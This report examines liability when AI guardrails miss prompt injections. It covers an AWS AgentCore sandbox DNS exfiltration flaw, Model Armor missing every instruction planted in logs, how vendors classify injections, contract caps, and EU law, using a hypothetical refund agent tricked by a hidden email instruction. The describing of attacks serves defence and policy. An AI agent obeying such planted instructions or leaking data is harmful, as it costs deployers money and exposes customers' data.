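| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces it |
| 1 November | AWS puts a first fix into production |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a more robust one |
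| 23 December | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| 30 December | AWS scores the flaw 7.5 and gives the researcher a $100 gift card |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the gap |

AWS said in a public statement that its services were "operating as expected" and that the sandbox needed DNS lookups to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AWS also recommended a DNS firewall to filter outgoing lookups. A retailer would have to set up and maintain both the private network and the firewall.

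AWS's *Resource management* now describes the sandbox as having "limited external network access". AWS also offers customers an automated audit of their settings, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which marks any custom interpreter in sandbox mode as non-compliant. From the result alone, a company would know that the sandbox was not private enough, but not that data could leave through DNS.

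In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo warned that the sandbox did not provide complete isolation and that organisations would have to adapt. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, classed the flaw as a hazard in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), because harm was plausible but nobody had reported any. According to the entry, the danger remains even though Amazon considers the behaviour intended.

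Amazon's classification of the behaviour as "operating as expected" is hard to reconcile with its conduct. The company reproduced the flaw, scored it, released a fix, withdrew it, and closed the gap a month after the findings became public. AWS may have had good technical reasons to withdraw the first fix, but the behaviour contradicted the isolation it had advertised, and matched its description of the service only after it changed that description.

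AWS gave this flaw the same severity score that NIST gave EchoLeak, so severity doesn't explain why it apparently got no CVE number. Flaws related to AgentCore can get CVE numbers. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), a bulletin issued the day BeyondTrust published, describes a flaw in a toolkit that developers install to build AgentCore agents. Customers had to update that toolkit themselves. AWS may reserve CVE numbers for flaws that customers have to patch, though two cases are too few to establish a policy. By that reasoning, the sandbox flaw also deserved a bulletin, because until April customers had to change their network mode to be safe.

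Customers could also have limited the damage by restricting the role's permissions. But BeyondTrust found that the toolkit's default role could read every S3 storage area and every stored password in the customer's account, so a retailer that kept this default would have exposed far more than a month of complaints.

### Google's reply about Model Armor

Shah reported to Google that Model Armor had missed every instruction planted in the log test. Shah says Google replied that bypasses of safety guardrails in its AI products were out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Shah is the only source for this reply and works for Amazon, a competitor, but did the research independently. Shah also filed a report with Microsoft about Prompt Shields but does not state the outcome.

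Google's published rules make the reply credible. Since first setting out which AI reports it would reward (Google, 2023), the company has separated attacks on other people from misuse of a product in one's own session. A prompt injection that changed a victim's account was in scope, while a jailbreak that only produced bad text for the user who typed it was not. Google also refused rewards for problems it already knew of.

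In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate programme. Two Google security managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Under the new rules, complaints about content, including jailbreaks, go to the feedback function inside each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this is because the feedback function records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

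Google's AI bug bounty programme covers data theft and harmful actions that result from indirect prompt injection, as Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, who both work for Google, confirm in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* is therefore too broad when it states that prompt injections are outside the programme. The same article lists attacks that alter a victim's data or leak sensitive information among those Google rewards, with up to $20,000 for the worst attacks on its main products.

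Google therefore rewards a report for what an attacker achieved. Getting past a filter is not enough.

### The same email, with three consequences

Microsoft also classes injections by their consequences. An injection is "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. It is "Important" if the victim first has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls the injection a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope.

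EchoLeak fits the first of these classes. Microsoft's classification has no entry for a guardrail that misses an attack, so the same malicious email could lead to different answers depending on where it arrives:

| Where the email gets past the guardrail | What happens | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider's own email assistant | The assistant sends a customer's data to the attacker | A vulnerability in the provider's product |
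| In the retailer's refund agent | The agent pays a wrong £40 refund | A vulnerability in the retailer's application |
| In a test of the guardrail alone | The detector reports nothing, and nobody loses anything | Not a vulnerability |

Intigriti, a company that runs reward programmes for other businesses, gives an example close to the second row. If an injection makes a customer-service chatbot look up and reveal another customer's order, CVSS can score the flaw because it has a measurable effect on confidentiality. Harmful or misleading output on its own doesn't fit the scale. A retailer with its own reward programme could therefore accept the wrong refund as a vulnerability, pay the person who reported it and tighten its permission rules, but it could not repair the classifier that let the email through.

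The provider could repair the classifier, but its rules give it little reason to treat the miss as urgent. Google's Cloud rules don't authorise researchers to test applications that customers host on its platform, so a researcher would need the retailer's permission to demonstrate the damage. Without a real application, a careful tester's report ends up in the third row. Shah responsibly let no command run in the log test, so there was no victim to report.

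### When a miss is a defect

Neither Google nor Microsoft argues at length for excluding missed attacks from vulnerabilities, but there is a good argument for it. Every detector misses some attacks, and one that stopped 99% of a million would still miss 10,000. If each miss counted as a vulnerability, customers would struggle to find the few flaws they could act on among 10,000 entries about single texts.

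Fixing one miss also achieves little, because an attacker can reword the text. *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an earlier set of rules from Google, distinguished a vulnerability, where "an identified loophole requires a fix", from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". A provider improves a detector by retraining it on many examples, so a steady supply of feedback may be more useful than a few prize-winning bypasses. Paying for each bypass could also attract thousands of reports that differ by a few words.

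This argument is convincing for a single missed text, but it doesn't cover a detector that fails on a whole kind of content. Model Armor missed all 32 attacks in cloud logs, which is too consistent to be chance. The detector probably has a specific weakness, and a customer whose agent reads logs needs to know about it.

Under the current rules, the provider may never tell that customer about the failure. Google didn't mention logs when it announced the new detector in May, so a retailer that had paid for the scans could not have learned from the announcement that its log-reading agent had probably been almost unprotected.

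Google's reason for preferring the feedback function is also weaker for a product like Model Armor. Someone who complains about a chatbot may not know which model wrote the answer, so an automatic record helps. A company that buys a guardrail has the scanned text, the settings and the verdict, and can send all three with its report. The exclusion makes less sense for Model Armor, which customers buy to detect attacks, than for a chatbot that a user has coaxed into writing something rude.

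Announcing a weakness can show attackers where to strike, which was a good reason to keep EchoLeak quiet until Microsoft had fixed it. But no fix can make a detector catch every attack, so a provider that waits for a complete fix will stay silent indefinitely. Attackers can open an account and test the detector themselves, while customers who haven't run their own tests don't know to protect themselves by removing a permission or requiring an employee's approval.

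A reasonable rule would distinguish three situations. If one attack gets through, the provider should add it to the training data. If the service fails to scan text it is documented to scan, the provider should fix this as an ordinary defect. If detection collapses for a recognisable kind of content, such as logs or contracts, the provider should tell customers which content and detector versions are affected, and publish the detection rate before and after any repair.

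The third kind of notice could be a line in the release notes giving the type of content and two detection rates. This would be more useful to the retailer than a CVE record. Under its rules, Google Cloud commits to assigning CVE numbers only to critical vulnerabilities, and a CVE record may give customers little information, as the single sentence about EchoLeak shows.

Until providers publish such notices, the retailer has to watch more than their security bulletins. ServiceNow and Amazon both responded by changing their documentation, and a customer who had read the old version had no particular reason to reread it. The retailer could save copies of the pages its agent's security depends on and use a program to detect changes. Such a program would have caught the change in the AgentCore sandbox's description from "no external access" to "limited external network access".

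## What contracts, law and official guidance leave with the deployer

When a guardrail misses something, the standard terms of Amazon and Google leave nearly all of the resulting loss with the deployer. The law gives a business like the retailer few ways to recover that loss from the provider.

### Promises about uptime

AWS's *Responsible AI*, a marketing page, advertises that Bedrock Guardrails "block up to 88% of harmful content". That figure sets no minimum and doesn't cover injections. In the contract, AWS supplies its services "as is" and gives no warranty that they will be free of errors or that a customer's content will be secure. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* sets targets for uptime, so the retailer may get a credit if Bedrock is down for an afternoon but gets nothing if Bedrock is running and misses an injection.

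The AWS Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, contains one general promise about security, which is that Amazon will take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers protect their content. The retailer could try to argue that Amazon breaks this promise if a guardrail never scans text that Amazon's documentation says it scans. But the agreement also makes customers responsible for configuring the services properly and for nearly everything that happens under their accounts.

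Even if the retailer proved that Amazon had broken the contract, it could recover little. Neither side is liable to the other for indirect losses or for lost profits or customers, and Amazon's total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that caused the loss. If the retailer had paid £600 for those services and its refund agent sent 125 wrong refunds of £40, the retailer would lose £5,000 and could recover at most £600.

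The cap does not apply to a customer's duty to defend and compensate Amazon if a third party brings a claim over the customer's use of the services, including a dispute between the customer and its own end users. If a shopper whose data had leaked through the refund agent sued Amazon, the retailer might have to pay Amazon's costs without limit.

Google Cloud's *Service Terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for deciding whether the agent suits the job, for giving it access to data and systems, and for supervising it in live use. The customer is also solely responsible for using, changing or leaving out safety filters when generating output. Amazon's *Responsible AI Policy* similarly makes customers and their end users responsible for all actions taken "based on" their use of AWS AI services.

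Preview features have even weaker terms. Google Cloud limits its liability for them to $25,000, or to the contract's general cap if that is lower. It also advises against processing personal data with them unless its documentation says otherwise. The exclusion rules that Google introduced for Model Armor in September were in preview, so the retailer should check the documentation before applying them to customers' emails. AWS limits its liability for a preview to what the customer paid for it in the past year, so it has no liability for a free preview.

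The contracts also affect how the retailer may test a guardrail. AWS allows customers to run benchmarks and publish the results if they include enough information for others to repeat the tests. Google Cloud has a similar rule, but customers must run the tests themselves. The retailer should therefore ask Google before hiring a security company to measure Model Armor's detection rate. AWS also prohibits using its AI services to "intentionally circumvent safety filters", which, read literally, could include sending test attacks to one's own agent. Amazon is unlikely to object, since it recommends testing, but written permission would remove the doubt.

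### Indemnities that depend on filters

All three companies promise to defend customers against claims that AI output infringes someone's intellectual property, for example by copying a protected text, and to pay the resulting damages. These promises, called indemnities, depend partly on the customer's guardrail settings. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* has the most specific conditions.

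| Provider | Claims the indemnity covers | Condition about filters |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Intellectual property claims over the output of listed Amazon services | The customer must not interfere with available filters or fail to enable them |
| Google | Intellectual property claims over unmodified output from listed services, and over Google's training data | For claims over output, the customer must not disable, modify, disregard or circumvent filters |
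| Microsoft | Certain intellectual property claims over output from covered products | For open-ended text generation on Azure OpenAI, the detectors for protected text and for user prompt attacks must both be set to block |

None of these indemnities covers the wrong refund. Google Cloud says explicitly that the actions an agent performs "are not Generated Output".

Whether the AWS indemnity applies also depends on the model. It covers Amazon's own products, such as its Nova models. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that Amazon added three services to the list in August, including agents for security work and for running software systems. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its models under its own terms, so a retailer that uses one for its refund agent has to look in those terms for any indemnity.

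Microsoft also requires a system prompt that tells the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must test its application for copied material, keep the report, and give it to Microsoft when making a claim. For open-ended text generation, Prompt Shields must block jailbreaks, presumably because a jailbreak could get the model to reproduce a protected work. Microsoft does not require customers to detect document attacks, so a retailer could meet the Prompt Shields condition with a guardrail that scans only user input and not the malicious email.

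This condition also conflicts with Microsoft's advice to consider switching a detector from block to annotate when it produces false positives. A customer that did this with the jailbreak detector could lose its copyright cover. It is unclear whether the refund agent's short replies count as open-ended text generation. If they don't, the extra filter requirements don't apply, but the system prompt and the test report are still required.

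These conditions bind only the customer, which may lose its indemnity if it turns a filter off. The provider owes the customer nothing if a filter that is on misses an attack.

### Who controls the agent's behaviour

The law firm Clifford Chance considers this arrangement contradictory. Its February 2026 briefing, *Agentic AI*, argues that the supplier largely controls whether an agent behaves properly, while the customer "absorbs the compliance consequences" if the agent's behaviour breaks the law. The customer may bear all the liability even if it configured the agent correctly. Standard indemnities rarely cover an agent's actions, and the usual exclusions rule out compensation for the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits, regulatory fines and deleted data.

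The firm adds that the agent acts within permissions the customer sets, so its argument is strongest for losses that good permission rules would not have prevented, such as a £40 refund that looks like any other.

Providers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. A guardrail service may earn a fraction of a penny for scanning an email, and the provider doesn't know whether the agent reading it can pay out £40 or £4 million. If providers had to cover every loss, they would have to charge cautious customers for the risks taken by careless ones.

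This justifies refusing to insure customers against every missed attack, but not refusing to promise that a guardrail scans what the documentation says it scans. Google Cloud already makes a comparable promise for its Premium Software, which customers install on their own systems. It guarantees for a year that the software will work largely as documented, and will repair it, replace it or refund prepaid amounts if it doesn't. A similar warranty for guardrails would give the retailer a remedy for an unscanned email without making the provider pay for every classifier error.

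Courts may not enforce the harshest terms as written. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* notes that courts are reluctant to read a contract as reducing a party's main obligation to a "mere declaration of intent". It is unclear how they would treat an agent that acts without human checkpoints, and a retailer will not pay lawyers to settle that question over a £40 loss.

Large customers can negotiate their contract terms. Clifford Chance recommends higher caps, wider indemnities, and rights to audit the supplier and obtain explanations, but accepts that these may be unavailable for off-the-shelf tools. It also says many contracts give the customer no right to see logs, suspend the agent in real time or get the supplier's help in an investigation. The retailer should settle these points before an incident, because after a wrong refund it will want to know what score the classifier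 gave the email.

### An airline and its chatbot

A deployer's contract with its supplier does not bind the deployer's own customers. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back, and Air Canada then refused to pay the difference.

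In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the other page.

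The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than an attack. The tribunal did not consider whether a supplier should reimburse the airline. But its reasoning would apply easily to the refund agent. If the agent told an honest customer that a £40 refund was available when the retailer's policy excluded it, and the customer relied on this, the retailer would struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming the model. Someone who had planted the instruction that produced the promise would have no claim against the retailer, since they knew the promise was false.

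Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* describes a general trend in cases around the world of courts holding people and companies liable, rather than the technology. It is less settled which standard of fault courts will apply to agents.

### Two meanings of "provider" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It can apply to a British retailer if its agent's output is used in the EU, for example in replies to customers in Ireland. The Act uses "provider" differently from the cloud industry. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

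The retailer that built its own refund agent is therefore probably both its provider and its deployer. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the retailer had bought a finished agent, it would normally be only a deployer.

Most of the Act's heavier duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight, and make it accurate and resistant to attack. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

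A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the retailer bought a general support agent and began using it to reject job applicants. The third rule would make the retailer the provider, even though it wrote none of the software. It would then need information that only its suppliers have. The Act requires the supplier of a component in a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the necessary information and technical access. This might help the retailer obtain a guardrail's detection rates.

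These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Paying small refunds is not on the high-risk list, so the most relevant duty for the refund agent is a simpler one, to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That duty has applied since August 2026. The retailer should design the agent to include this disclosure in its replies.

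AWS's terms list the AI Act among the laws that customers must comply with. This requirement can assign tasks between Amazon and its customers, but it cannot cancel the duties that the Act gives Amazon for its own models. The Act also does not decide who compensates the retailer for the £40. A regulator can fine a company for breaking the Act, but the fine would not repay the retailer.

### Whose losses the new Product Liability Directive covers

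The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation and treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

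| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's property | Yes, unless they use it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted personal files | Yes, unless the person uses them for work |
| A company's lost money | No |
| A person's lost money without any of the damage above | No |

The wrong refund falls outside the Directive because the retailer is a company and has lost only money. Moffatt's loss would not have qualified either.

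The Directive could help customers who use other kinds of agents. Suppose the retailer sold an app with an agent that organises family photographs, and a hidden instruction made the agent delete them. A customer in the EU could claim against the retailer as the app's manufacturer. The customer might also have a claim against the maker of a defective component, which could be a model or a guardrail. Neither company could use its contract terms to avoid liability to the customer.

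It is uncertain whether missing one attack makes a guardrail defective. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a detector that missed nearly every instruction in a common type of document would be easier to call defective. But if the retailer paid the customer first, Amazon's or Google's terms might still limit what the retailer could recover from its supplier.

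### Official advice to adopters

Government guidance also leaves most of the precautions to the organisation that adopts an agent. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), by six cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and plan for agents to behave unexpectedly.

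A support agent that only drafts replies would fit this advice better than one that pays refunds. The law firm Ashfords similarly says in *Agentic AI* that a low-risk tool can become high-risk if a business connects it to the wrong systems or gives it too much authority, even if the supplier is reputable.

The agencies' guidance creates no legal duty, but a court might consider it when deciding whether the retailer had been careless. A retailer that had let its agent pay unlimited refunds would find it hard to justify that choice.

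There is little survey evidence on who deployers think is responsible for a missed prompt injection, or on which guardrails they have switched on. It is therefore hard to say how many have left a gap because they believed the provider had covered it.

### Who pays for the wrong refund?

Suppose the refund agent runs on Bedrock under Amazon's standard terms, with a guardrail that scans incoming emails. The guardrail misses an instruction hidden in one of them, and the agent refunds £40 to a customer whose kettle arrived intact.

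1. The retailer loses the £40 as soon as the payment goes through.
2. It can demand the money back from the sender, who obtained it by fraud. If the sender used a false name, finding them would cost more than the refund.
3. It can ask Amazon to pay. Amazon gave no warranty that the guardrail would detect the instruction, and its indemnity covers only intellectual property claims.
4. It can claim on its insurance, if the policy covers payments made by its own software and the loss exceeds the excess (the part the policyholder pays). One £40 refund almost certainly would not.

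The retailer therefore bears the loss. Other failures of the same agent would have somewhat different results:

| What the agent does | Who has a claim against the retailer | What the retailer could recover from Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a wrong £40 refund | Nobody | Almost certainly nothing |
| Promises an honest customer a refund that the policy excludes | The customer, if a court follows *Moffatt* | Almost certainly nothing |
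| Emails a customer's address to a stranger | The customer, under data protection law | Possibly something if Amazon broke its own security or data protection duties, normally up to the cap |
| Copies a protected text into a reply | The owner of the text | Defence and damages, if the model is on Amazon's list and the retailer met the conditions |

Since the retailer can't recover a wrong refund under the contract, it has to limit its losses in advance. Bristows suggests a trial phase so the customer can watch how an agent behaves before committing to full use. The retailer could have the agent propose refunds for a month while employees make the payments. It could then allow automatic refunds up to a daily limit that it can afford to lose. If the limit were £400, an attacker who found a reliable way past the guardrail overnight could take ten £40 refunds before the payment system stopped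 paying.
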